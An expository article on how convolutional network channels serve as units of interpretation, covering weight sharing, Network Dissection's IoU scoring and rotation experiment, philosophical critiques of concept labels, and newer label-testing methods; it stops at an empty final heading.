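# Feature groups in convolutional networks: channels as units of meaning

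## Neurons, filters and channels

A convolutional neural network processes an image by applying small sets of weights, called filters, at every position of a grid. Each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a channel (or "feature map" in older papers). The neurons that compute one channel all have the same weights and make up a feature group. Because they all perform the same calculation, researchers studying what a network has learned usually treat the group as a unit and ask whether it represents something a person would recognise, such as snow, a curve or a dog's ear.

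That question reflects a wider belief about neural networks, which Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes as a narrative that many machine-learning researchers share. According to this narrative, networks now do tasks that only people could do before, and people use concepts to do them, so networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them in particular weights, units, filters, channels or layers. The last step does not follow, because a network could learn to recognise snow and spread what it has learned over hundreds of channels, none of which means "snow" on its own.

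### How a network computes one activation

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. During training, an algorithm measures the errors in the network's predictions and changes each weight and bias a little in the direction that should reduce those errors.

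In a fully connected layer every neuron takes input from the whole of the previous layer. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input only from a small patch of it, the neuron's receptive field. For the neuron at row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$, the activation is

$$a_k(i,j) = \varphi\Big(b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} w_k(c,u,v)\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_c(i+u, j+v)$ is the input value in channel $c$ of the previous layer, $u$ rows down and $v$ columns across from the top left corner of the patch. The filter is the set of weights $w_k$, $b_k$ is the bias and $\varphi$ is the activation function. The sum over $c$ means that a filter has a separate slice of weights for each input channel. A filter applied to a colour photograph has three slices, and filters deeper in the network often have several hundred. The weights and bias do not depend on the position $(i,j)$, so every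 neuron of channel $k$ computes the same function of its own patch.

In this example, a greyscale image is 5 by 5 pixels. Its two left columns are 0 (black) and the others are 1 (white), so every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A 3 by 3 filter has (−1, 0, 1) in every row, a bias of 0 and ReLU as its activation function. At the far left, the filter covers the values 0, 0, 1 in each of three rows. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the sum is 3. One step to the right, the filter covers 0, 1, 1 in each row, and the sum is again 3. After another step, it covers 1, 1, 1 in each row, where the −1 and the 1 cancel, so the sum is 0. The sums are the same at each of the three heights where the filter fits, so the output is a 3 by 3 grid with 3, 3, 0 in every row.

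The nine neurons that produce that grid share nine weights. With separate weights, they would need 81. The channel responds to a step from dark to light, from left to right. The mirror image gives sums of −3, which ReLU turns into zeros, and a horizontal edge gives zeros everywhere. The layer needs more filters to respond to those edges, and an ordinary convolutional layer does not tie a filter to a rotated copy of itself.

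Real layers are much larger. According to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features*, conv5_3, a late convolutional layer in the 2014 image classifier VGG-16, has 512 channels. For the usual input size, each channel is a 14 by 14 grid, so the layer contains 512 × 196 = 100,352 neurons but only 512 feature groups. Molnar prefers channels because networks often contain millions of neurons, and looking at a picture for each would take too long. Looking at one for each channel is still a lot of work, since the nine convolutional layers he counts in the classifier Inception V1 have over 5,000 channels.

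### Where weight sharing came from

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, wanted a network that would recognise a pattern wherever it appeared. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) sorted the cells of each layer into "cell-planes", arrays of cells that have the same arrangement of inputs, shifted in parallel from cell to cell. His equations likewise index connection strengths by plane but not by position. The network learned without labels. For each pattern, the learning procedure selected strongly responding cells, at most one per plane, strengthened their input connections, and made the same changes to every other cell in that plane. Each plane thus came to respond to one feature at all positions. Fukushima modelled the network on the visual system, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether synapses in a real visual system change together in this way.

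LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined shared weights with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the output error. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network on digits from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Its first layer had 12 groups of 64 neurons, and each group applied one set of 25 weights across the image. The layer had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 free parameters. Of these, 768 were biases, because each neuron had its own. Two neurons in the same group could therefore give different activations for identical patches.

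The group closed that gap in a second network, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). Its first layer had 4 groups of 576 neurons, and the neurons in each group shared one set of 26 weights, including the bias, as in the formula above. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, and it misread 3.4% of the test digits. The group argued that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, and that a network with fewer free parameters is more likely to generalise correctly. They did not share weights to make the network interpretable, and channels became convenient to study as a by-product of reducing the number of parameters.

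The word "group" also appears in "grouped convolution", which is easy to confuse with the feature group. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every filter takes input from all the channels of the previous layer. In a grouped convolution, the designer divides those channels into sets, and each filter takes input from only one set. This restricts which channels can influence which others but doesn't change how weights are shared within a channel. The second Bell Laboratories network used an early relative of the idea. Each of the 12 channels in its third layer took input from only one or two of the four channels below, which left the network with, in the paper's words, "two almost independent modules". These connections used 20 blocks of 5 by 5 weights, instead of the 48 needed for full connection. All 64 neurons in each of the 12 channels still had identical weights.

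### What shared weights guarantee

Identical patches produce identical activations wherever they lie in the image. If the black part of the example image grows from two columns to three, the output row changes from 3, 3, 0 to 0, 3, 3, so the response moves with the edge. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, write this property, called equivariance, as $f(Tx) = Ty$, where $y$ is the feature map of an image $x$ and $T$ is a shift.

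Mitchell and Bowers also tested how the property affects learning, using a task that the psychologist Gary Marcus posed for neural networks in 1998. The network must copy a five-digit binary number from its input to its output. It trains on the 16 even numbers, which all end in 0, and is tested on the 16 odd ones. A fully connected layer learned the training set perfectly but got only 12% of the test right, averaged over 100 runs, while a convolutional layer got 100% of both. Training doesn't change the weights attached to an input that is always 0, so the fully connected layer never learned what to do with a final 1. The convolutional layer handled the last digit with the same weights it had trained on the other positions. The task is tiny and suits the method exactly, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how much it helps with photographs.

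The guarantee has exceptions at the borders, where part of the patch lies outside the image and the designer has to supply the missing values. The zip-code network assumed a constant background of −1, and its successor placed the 16 by 16 digit in a 28 by 28 frame. Such padding can create features that are not in the image. If zeros surround an entirely white image, the edge filter of the example gives a response of 3 along the left border. The spacing of neurons can also cause exceptions. Neighbouring neurons in the first layer of the zip-code network had receptive fields two pixels apart, so moving a digit by one pixel did not simply move the map.

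More important for interpretation, weight sharing does not make the shared function pick out a single concept. The formula holds for any weights, including random ones. The edge filter gives the same response to the side of a door, the border of a shadow and the stroke of a letter. A channel deep in a network may respond consistently at every position to several unrelated things.

The neurons of a feature group share weights and so compute the same thing at different positions, but later layers can still treat those positions differently. The last hidden layer of the second Bell Laboratories network had 12 channels of 4 by 4, and each of the ten output neurons, one per digit, had a separate weight for each of those 192 positions. Calculated from the layer sizes in the paper, these weights and the output neurons' biases make up 1,930 of the network's 2,578 free parameters. A stroke at the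 top left could count in favour of a 7, while the same stroke at the bottom right could count against it.

### Turning a grid into one number

A conv5_3 channel's response to an image is a grid of 196 numbers, although people speak of it as if it were one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have an independent meaning, and they count any function that gives a single number for each input as a unit. A channel therefore counts as a unit only after someone chooses how to reduce its grid to one number, and that choice can change the result.

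The edge filter again makes a convenient example. In each of the three images below, all five rows are the same.

| Image row | Output row | Mean | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 (gradual brightening) | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (sharp edge at the right) | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (sharp edge at the left) | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |

The channel responds most to gradual brightening when its activations are averaged over positions, and most to a sharp edge when only the maximum is taken. Neither summary shows whether an edge is at the left or the right, so finding that out requires reading the activations position by position. A researcher who collects the images with the highest response to see what a channel is for will collect different images under the two summaries, and may give the channel a different name.

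The Bell Laboratories network followed each of its feature-extracting layers with one that averages small blocks of neighbouring activations. Fukushima instead used "C-cells", which respond strongly whenever at least one cell in their area does. This is closer to taking the maximum. Whether the average or the maximum is the more natural summary of a channel therefore depends on what the next layer does with it.

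The choice also affects feature visualisation, in which a researcher computes an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Learned Features* gives one formula for a single neuron and another for a channel. The channel formula sums the activations at all positions with equal weight, so maximising it favours an image that repeats the pattern throughout. The formula for a single neuron depends only on the part of the image inside that neuron's receptive field.

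Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish studies that check labels by what they call granularity. Most of the vision studies in their survey score a whole image at a time, while those that follow Network Dissection, a method for matching channels to labelled concepts, score each pixel. Suppose a channel responds to grass, and most dogs in a collection of photographs stand on lawns. The channel would look like a fairly good dog detector if scored on whole images, but not if scored on each pixel, because its active positions lie around the dogs and not on them.

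### Directions, polysemantic channels and superposition

A channel is not the only candidate for a unit. One can also take a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer, with the same weights at every position:

$$d(i,j) = \sum_k v_k\, a_k(i,j)$$

Such a combination is called a direction, because the weights $v_k$ define a direction in the space whose axes are the channels. A single channel is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The formula for $d$ is a convolution with a 1-by-1 filter, so a direction also yields a grid whose entries all come from the same weights. The argument from weight sharing for treating a channel as one thing therefore applies equally to any direction. If channels deserve special attention, it must be for another reason, such as evidence that people can interpret them more often than other directions.

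*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for interpretability researchers, points out that the literature uses "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in the world that the network responds to. The essay borrows the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is what carries the representation, such as the activation of a unit, and the content is what it represents, such as dog heads or fur. Channels, feature groups and directions are possible vehicles, and concepts are possible contents. Whether a network represents dogs at all is a question about content, separate from the question of whether a single channel is the vehicle.

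A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The essay takes both terms from Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 also described an ideal classifier in which each neuron would fire for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog snout.

One hypothesis is that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with two channels has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can encode three features as directions 120 degrees apart if activations can be negative as well as positive. When one feature is present alone, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the other two is −0.5. A later ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three features remain distinguishable.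 When two features are present at once, the reading for each falls to 0.5, and when all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear in the same place.

In this arrangement both channels are polysemantic, since each responds to more than one feature. Polysemantic channels are therefore expected under superposition, but they do not prove it. Two features can lie along perpendicular directions that run diagonally between two channels. Both channels then respond to both features, although the layer encodes no more features than it has channels.

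### When does a part of a network represent a concept?

The claim that a channel "means" snow needs an account of what would make it true. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and Freiesleben avoids the dispute by describing their functions. Concepts sort things. The concept of a metro, for example, applies to the Munich and London systems but not to most other objects. Concepts also give people abilities, so a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never met before. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This criterion is generous, and Freiesleben notes that the set of human concepts changes, since "smartphone" was not among them a hundred years ago.

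From these two roles he derives two conditions. A part of a model represents a learned concept if

1. it is active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and
2. removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction (functional role).

His example is a network that can add. A part of the network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at common addition problems it could solve before.

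Neither condition is enough on its own. A channel could be active on every snowy image but have no influence on the output, because the later layers give it weights near zero. Another channel could supply something that nearly all predictions depend on, such as edges. Removing it would damage the recognition of snow along with everything else, so the damage wouldn't show that the channel represents snow. Some image classifiers wrongly rely on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. If a channel in such a network is active on snow, and switching it off stops the network from calling snowy huskies wolves, there is a good case that the channel carries the concept of snow and that the network uses it.

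The conditions leave two matters open. First, the coactivation condition, read literally, requires a channel to be active when the concept is present but doesn't require it to be inactive otherwise, so a channel that is always on would pass. Freiesleben's remark that a concept applies to some objects and not to others suggests a stricter reading, which Oikarinen and colleagues explicitly support by saying that a good explanation of a unit should describe which inputs activate it strongly and which do not. Second, Freiesleben grants that models mostly represent concepts only approximately, but he sets no threshold for how often a channel must respond or how much damage its removal must do, so each experimenter has to choose one. Comparing a channel's activations with labelled images tests only coactivation. Testing its functional role requires changing the channel and recording what happens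 to the predictions.

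## Matching channels to labelled concepts: Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT automated the comparison of channels with labelled images. They treated each channel as a program for marking one concept in a photograph, and measured how well its strongest activations covered the regions labelled with that concept. The method needs no further training and leaves the network unchanged.

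### The labelled images

The photographs come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from existing collections. It covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but the researchers count 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words occur in more than one category.

Most labels for objects, parts and materials apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and left out 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only concepts with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

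### From activations to a score

Bau and colleagues first set a separate threshold for each channel. They run all of Broden through the network, collect the activations of channel $k$ at every position of every image, and choose the value $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. A channel with small activations therefore has about as much active area as one with large activations.

The channel's grid is much coarser than the photograph. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, it has only 13 by 13 positions. The group enlarges the grid to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring activations. Each activation sits at the centre of its neuron's receptive field. The pixels where the enlarged grid reaches $T_k$ make up the active region $M_k(x)$ of image $x$, and the pixels labelled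 with concept $c$ make up $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union of the two regions, with both sums taken over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in". Suppose a channel's active regions cover 400 pixels, the labelled regions cover 600, and the two overlap in 200. The union is 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, because adding the two areas counts the overlap twice. The IoU is 200 / 800 = 0.25.

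Because the score sums over all images before dividing, a channel can't get a high score from a few perfect examples. Say those pixels lie in two images. In the first, the active and labelled regions are the same 100 pixels. In the second, 300 active pixels and 500 labelled ones overlap in 100. The images have IoUs of 1 and 0.14, which average 0.57, but the score for the dataset is still 0.25.

The sums leave out images that have no label from the concept's category. Otherwise, a channel that responds to wheels would get a lower score for responding to wheels in photographs whose parts nobody had labelled.

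Network Dissection counts a channel as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If a channel passes for several concepts, the paper assigns it the one with the highest IoU. To describe a whole layer, the paper counts "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that at least one channel matches, so ten channels for "dog" add only one to the count.

### Labels by layer, architecture and training task

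In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the labels in the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appear in the fifth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the project, gives numbers for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. These numbers are based on human judgement rather than the IoU cut-off. Raters described each channel after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the description was valid. The table counts the channels with a valid description, and its last two columns show how often raters approved of the automatic label and of the human description for those channels.

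| Layer | Channels | With a valid description | Colour or texture | Material | Part, object or scene | Automatic label approved | Human description approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 2 | 26 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 2 | 137 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 9 | 158 | 59% | 82% |
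| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 8 | 151 | 71% | 91% |

Three quarters of the conv5 channels had a valid description, and 114 of those descriptions named an object, although the network was trained only on scene labels and not on labels for objects such as beds or cars. The automatic labels did worse than the human ones in every layer, especially in conv1, where Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns. The comparison leaves out every channel that people could not describe, so it doesn't show how good the automatic labels are for those channels.

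Bau and colleagues compared architectures by counting unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet (Inception V1) and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are kinds of object. The group suggests that detecting the several objects in a scene helps a network recognise it.

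The ranking partly reflects size, because a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG came first. They also widened conv5 of AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels and removed the fully connected layers above it. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected.

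The training task affected the kinds of labels as well as their number. Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or putting video frames in order. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. One that learned to predict the sound that goes with a video frame had a channel for cars, though with an IoU of only 0.063. These differences are some evidence that the labels reflect what each network learned, since a quirk of the scoring would produce similar labels whatever the task.

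### The rotation experiment

Finding many detectors among the channels is not enough reason to prefer channels to other directions, which Network Dissection can score in the same way and which might match concepts just as often. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that single high-level units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. If that were true in general, most directions would match some concept, and channels would do so only because they are directions.

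Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of conv5 in the AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position, the activations of these channels form a list of 256 numbers, $f(x)$. The group multiplied this list by a random rotation $Q$, a 256 by 256 matrix that turns the space without stretching it. Each entry of $Qf(x)$ is a new unit that mixes the original channels. They then labelled the new units in the same way as the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If directions in general matched concepts, it should have had about as many, although for different concepts.

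They also tried partial rotations, using $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ running from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation) in steps of 0.2. The further they rotated the layer, the fewer detectors they found. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The count fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which had more detectors before rotation.

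The rotation doesn't destroy any information. If $g$ is the rest of the network, the original output is $g(f(x))$. A network that first undoes the rotation, $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$, gives exactly the same output from the rotated activations $r = Qf(x)$. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations directly. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, then reinitialised and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

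An idealised calculation shows how mixing channels can remove a match. Suppose each channel responds to its own concept, the active regions are equally large and do not overlap, and a new unit gives the same positive weight to 128 channels and a negative weight to the rest. The new unit's strongest activations are then spread evenly over 128 concepts, so its IoU with any one of them is at most 1/128, or about 0.008, far below the cut-off. Real random weights are uneven, so a few channels dominate some mixtures, which may be why the count did not fall by more than 80%.

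The experiment is good evidence that training had lined concepts up with channels more often than chance would, but it doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each channel separately, so rotating the channels before that step would change what the network computes. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each channel's activations, provides another hint. Adding it to AlexNet left accuracy about the same (50.5%, against 50.0%) but markedly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues offer the intuition that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

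Random directions are also a weak baseline. The rotation experiment did not include directions fitted to a concept, and a direction fitted to "dog" might match dogs better than any channel does.

### How good is an IoU of 0.3?

Freiesleben finds the scores unimpressive. The best example in *Network Dissection* is a ResNet-152 channel that matches "train" with an IoU of 0.293, which he reads as only a 30% match between activations and concept. He also objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is very low and unexplained. Even so, by his account, only a small fraction of ResNet's channels pass it, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any channel, while up to 37 channels match "airplane".

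The first objection takes the IoU too literally. If two regions are equally large and have an IoU of 0.293, then 45% of each lies inside the other. More importantly, the threshold puts a ceiling on the score. A channel's active region covers only about 0.5% of the pixels in the dataset. If a concept fills 2% of them, the overlap can't be more than 0.5% and the union can't be less than 2%, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. This holds even if every active pixel lies on the concept. In general, for an active share $\tau$ and a concept share $c$,

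$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(\tau, c)}{\max(\tau, c)}$$

A perfect train detector would score 0.293 if trains filled about 1.7% of the pixels. Without knowing how much of Broden trains fill, we can't tell whether 0.293 is close to perfect. The calculation is also approximate, because the 0.5% applies to all of Broden, but the score uses only images with labels from the right category. If a channel's activations are concentrated in those images, its active share there is larger and the maximum possible score changes.

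The same arithmetic shows how demanding the cut-off is. If a fraction $p$ of the active region lies on the concept, the IoU is $p\tau / (\tau + c - p\tau)$. Setting the IoU to the cut-off of 0.04 and $\tau$ to 0.5% gives the last column below.

| Share of pixels the concept fills | Highest possible IoU | Part of the active region that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
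| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

Freiesleben's complaint is justified for small concepts. A channel can count as a detector for a concept that fills 0.5% of the pixels even when 92% of the channel's active region lies elsewhere. The overlap is still about fifteen times what would be expected by chance, but "detector" is a generous word for such a channel. The cut-off is strict for a concept that fills a tenth of all pixels, and no channel can qualify as a detector for a concept that fills more than an eighth.

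Zhou and colleagues defend the 0.5% threshold by arguing that looser ones give vaguer labels. One of their channels responded selectively to paintings and another to horses, but with a larger active region, both matched "brown" best. This fits the formula for the ceiling, since a large active region can score well only against a concept that also covers a large area. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that any particular channel is labelled correctly.

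The 37 channels that match "airplane" are harder to dismiss. Some may pass only because the cut-off is low, though the two best have IoUs of 0.172 and 0.156. Others may respond to different views, since Zhou and colleagues observed that detectors for the same object prefer different appearances. Either way, more than one channel in this network matches "airplane". Objects with more detectors don't tend to have better ones, as the correlation between the number of detectors and their average IoU was only 0.08 in ResNet-152. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify groups of channels that represent a concept jointly. IoU also doesn't measure whether the network uses a channel, and testing that requires switching the channel off.

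### Which concept did the channel match?

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz argues that example images do not settle which concept a unit stands for, so a high IoU would not settle it either. He distinguishes a concept's extension (all the things it applies to) from its meaning. Labelled images supply only part of an extension, and many meanings can fit the same part.

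One of his arguments, about the fixed list of concepts, is a version of Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation in a limited set may be false because the true one is not in the set. Network Dissection always picks the best match from Broden. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as a concept that Broden lacks. They also mention that a channel for the legs of wooden stools would get a low score for "chair" and might receive no label.

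A longer list wouldn't remove the other difficulty, which Räz takes from W. V. O. Quine's work on the indeterminacy of reference. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the same pixels in a photograph of an airliner, so measuring overlap with those pixels can't show which one the network is responding to. Räz discusses a 2020 version of the method, in which a segmentation program finds the regions, but the argument applies equally to regions marked by hand.

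The dissection papers contain cases much like his example. One GoogLeNet channel labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 0.144, responds to white ellipsoids as well as to jets. People described an AlexNet channel with the automatic label "crosswalk" as responding to horizontal lines, and they gave the label "windows" to another that was automatically labelled "chequered".

Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued its training on Places365, and found that 139 of the 256 conv5 channels kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour, and only 13 to a similar kind of object. One channel changed from white dogs to waterfalls. It may have been responding to something white and textured all along, and "dog" was the nearest word for it in the first network. Retraining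 also changed the weights, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Räz's argument is weaker against a score computed over the whole dataset than against a handful of example images. If the channel also responds to shiny tubes in Broden that are not planes, its IoU for "airplane" falls. How much this helps depends on how varied the images are. Räz proposes combining methods with different weaknesses and testing them on synthetic images whose intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, are known in advance.

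### Testing the scores, and testing the labels

Since 2017 researchers have proposed many other ways of scoring a label. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of them by damaging correct labels. Their missing-labels test deletes half of a concept's positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. Their extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too general. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of the neurons in every version of the tests.

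IoU was one of only five scores that passed. In experiments on real neurons, it fell for 93.6% of them when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. The usual practice of looking only at the strongest activations failed. Suppose a neuron is active on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Someone who looks only at the images that activate it would accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because they all show animals. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

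This result weakens the human check in *Network Dissection*, where raters also saw only the patches with the highest activations. They approved 71% of the automatic labels they judged in conv5, but some of those labels may be too general, and the check could not have revealed this.

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose correct label they knew, such as those in the final layer, each of which stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation between activations and labels did best at 0.877, followed by IoU at 0.814, while the share of strongly activating images that show the concept reached 0.672. They attribute the difference between correlation and IoU to the threshold, which discards information and is unlikely to suit every neuron.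 They tuned the IoU threshold on a small sample of neurons in each setting, whereas Network Dissection always uses 0.5%, so 0.814 may overstate how well its version of IoU performs.

Several newer labelling methods don't need marked regions. CLIP-Dissect, for instance, finds words for the images that activate a neuron by using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that tests each proposed label on new images. It works with a network's second-to-last layer. In a ResNet, each neuron in that layer is the average of one channel of the last convolutional layer.

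The SIEVE procedure first discards neurons without a clear preference, keeping those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than about ten times the median. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 images with the highest activations, crops them to the region that activates the neuron most, and clusters the crops by appearance. CLIP then picks the two best-fitting descriptions for each cluster from a fixed list, so one neuron can receive several labels. To check each label, SIEVE uses an image generator to produce pictures from it and measures the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, a label about a curly, dense coat had an activation rate of 0.98, while one about small, round whiskers had 0.26, so SIEVE would keep the first and drop the second.

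On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average activation rate was 86.3% for SIEVE's labels, 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect's and 45.0% for Network Dissection's. Part of SIEVE's lead comes from removing labels with a low activation rate before calculating the average. Without that step, its average was 72.9%, which is still well above the others but is also raised by leaving out the neurons that are hardest to label. The check also depends on the image generator. SIEVE's average was 75.5% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, which look unlike the generated pictures, compared with 84.4% for one trained on scenes.

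The activation rate can also accept labels that are too narrow, a bias that Oikarinen and colleagues had already described. The rate is a form of what they call precision, which is the share of inputs showing a concept that activate the neuron. Precision failed their missing-labels test. A neuron that responds to every curly coat will respond just as reliably to curly brown poodles, so the narrower label passes too. They suggest combining precision on generated images with a measurement of how many strongly activating real images show the concept. "Curly brown poodle" would do badly on the second measurement if the neuron also responded to white poodles and sheep.

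Generated images could also help with Räz's problem, but only if someone chooses them for that purpose. A generated image of a plane still shows a shiny tube, so a strong response to it could mean that the channel detects planes or that it detects shiny tubes. Telling these apart requires images of shiny tubes that are not planes, and of planes that do not look like shiny tubes.

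## Asking people what a channel responds to

Network Dissection can only label a channel with words from its list, whereas a person may recognise something the list leaves out. To show people what a channel responds to, researchers either search a collection for the photographs that activate it most or compute a new image. For years they judged these pictures by eye. Since 2020, several groups have run experiments to measure how well the pictures help people predict what a channel will do.

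### Photographs and computed images

The simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the few that activate the channel most. The channel responds to these images, but it may not be clear what in them it responds to, because things in photographs tend to occur together. *Learned Features* describes a channel whose top images show a dog and a tennis ball. The channel could be responding to the dog, the ball or both.

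Feature visualisation avoids such coincidences by building an image from scratch. The network's weights stay fixed, and an algorithm changes the pixels instead. For channel $k$, it looks for

$$I^* = \arg\max_{I} \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j;\,I)$$

where $a_k(i,j;\,I)$ is the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ when the network's input is image $I$, and "arg max" means the image for which the sum is largest. The algorithm starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the sum, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that increases it, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient ascent.

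Without further constraints, the result is often an uninterpretable, noisy pattern. Researchers therefore shift, rotate or rescale the image between steps, penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, or use an image generator trained on photographs. These constraints make the image easier to interpret, but they also influence its content, so not everything in it comes from the channel.

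The same method can search for the image with the lowest activation. For unit 484 in layer mixed4d of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), wheels give the highest activation before the ReLU and something with eyes gives the lowest. After the ReLU, later layers receive no signal for eyes from this unit. But eyes near a wheel could still weaken the unit's response to the wheel, and the usual image, which shows only what gives the highest activation, doesn't show this.

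### What the words "floppy ear" leave out

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) paired GoogLeNet's activations with feature visualisations and called the result a "semantic dictionary". They used pictures for the entries because describing a channel in words loses information. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the length and droopiness of the ears and in what surrounds them. If a researcher labels them all "floppy ear", they look like duplicates.

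People can recognize some things by sight that have no name. Olah and colleagues mention the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. They could describe it in a phrase, so it counts as a human concept under Freiesleben's criterion, but no list of single words would contain it. Olah and colleagues also expect networks to learn some patterns that people cannot describe.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons not yet understood. The network's floppy-ear detectors are therefore good evidence that meaningful channels exist, but not that they are common in other networks.

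### Objections to reading the pictures

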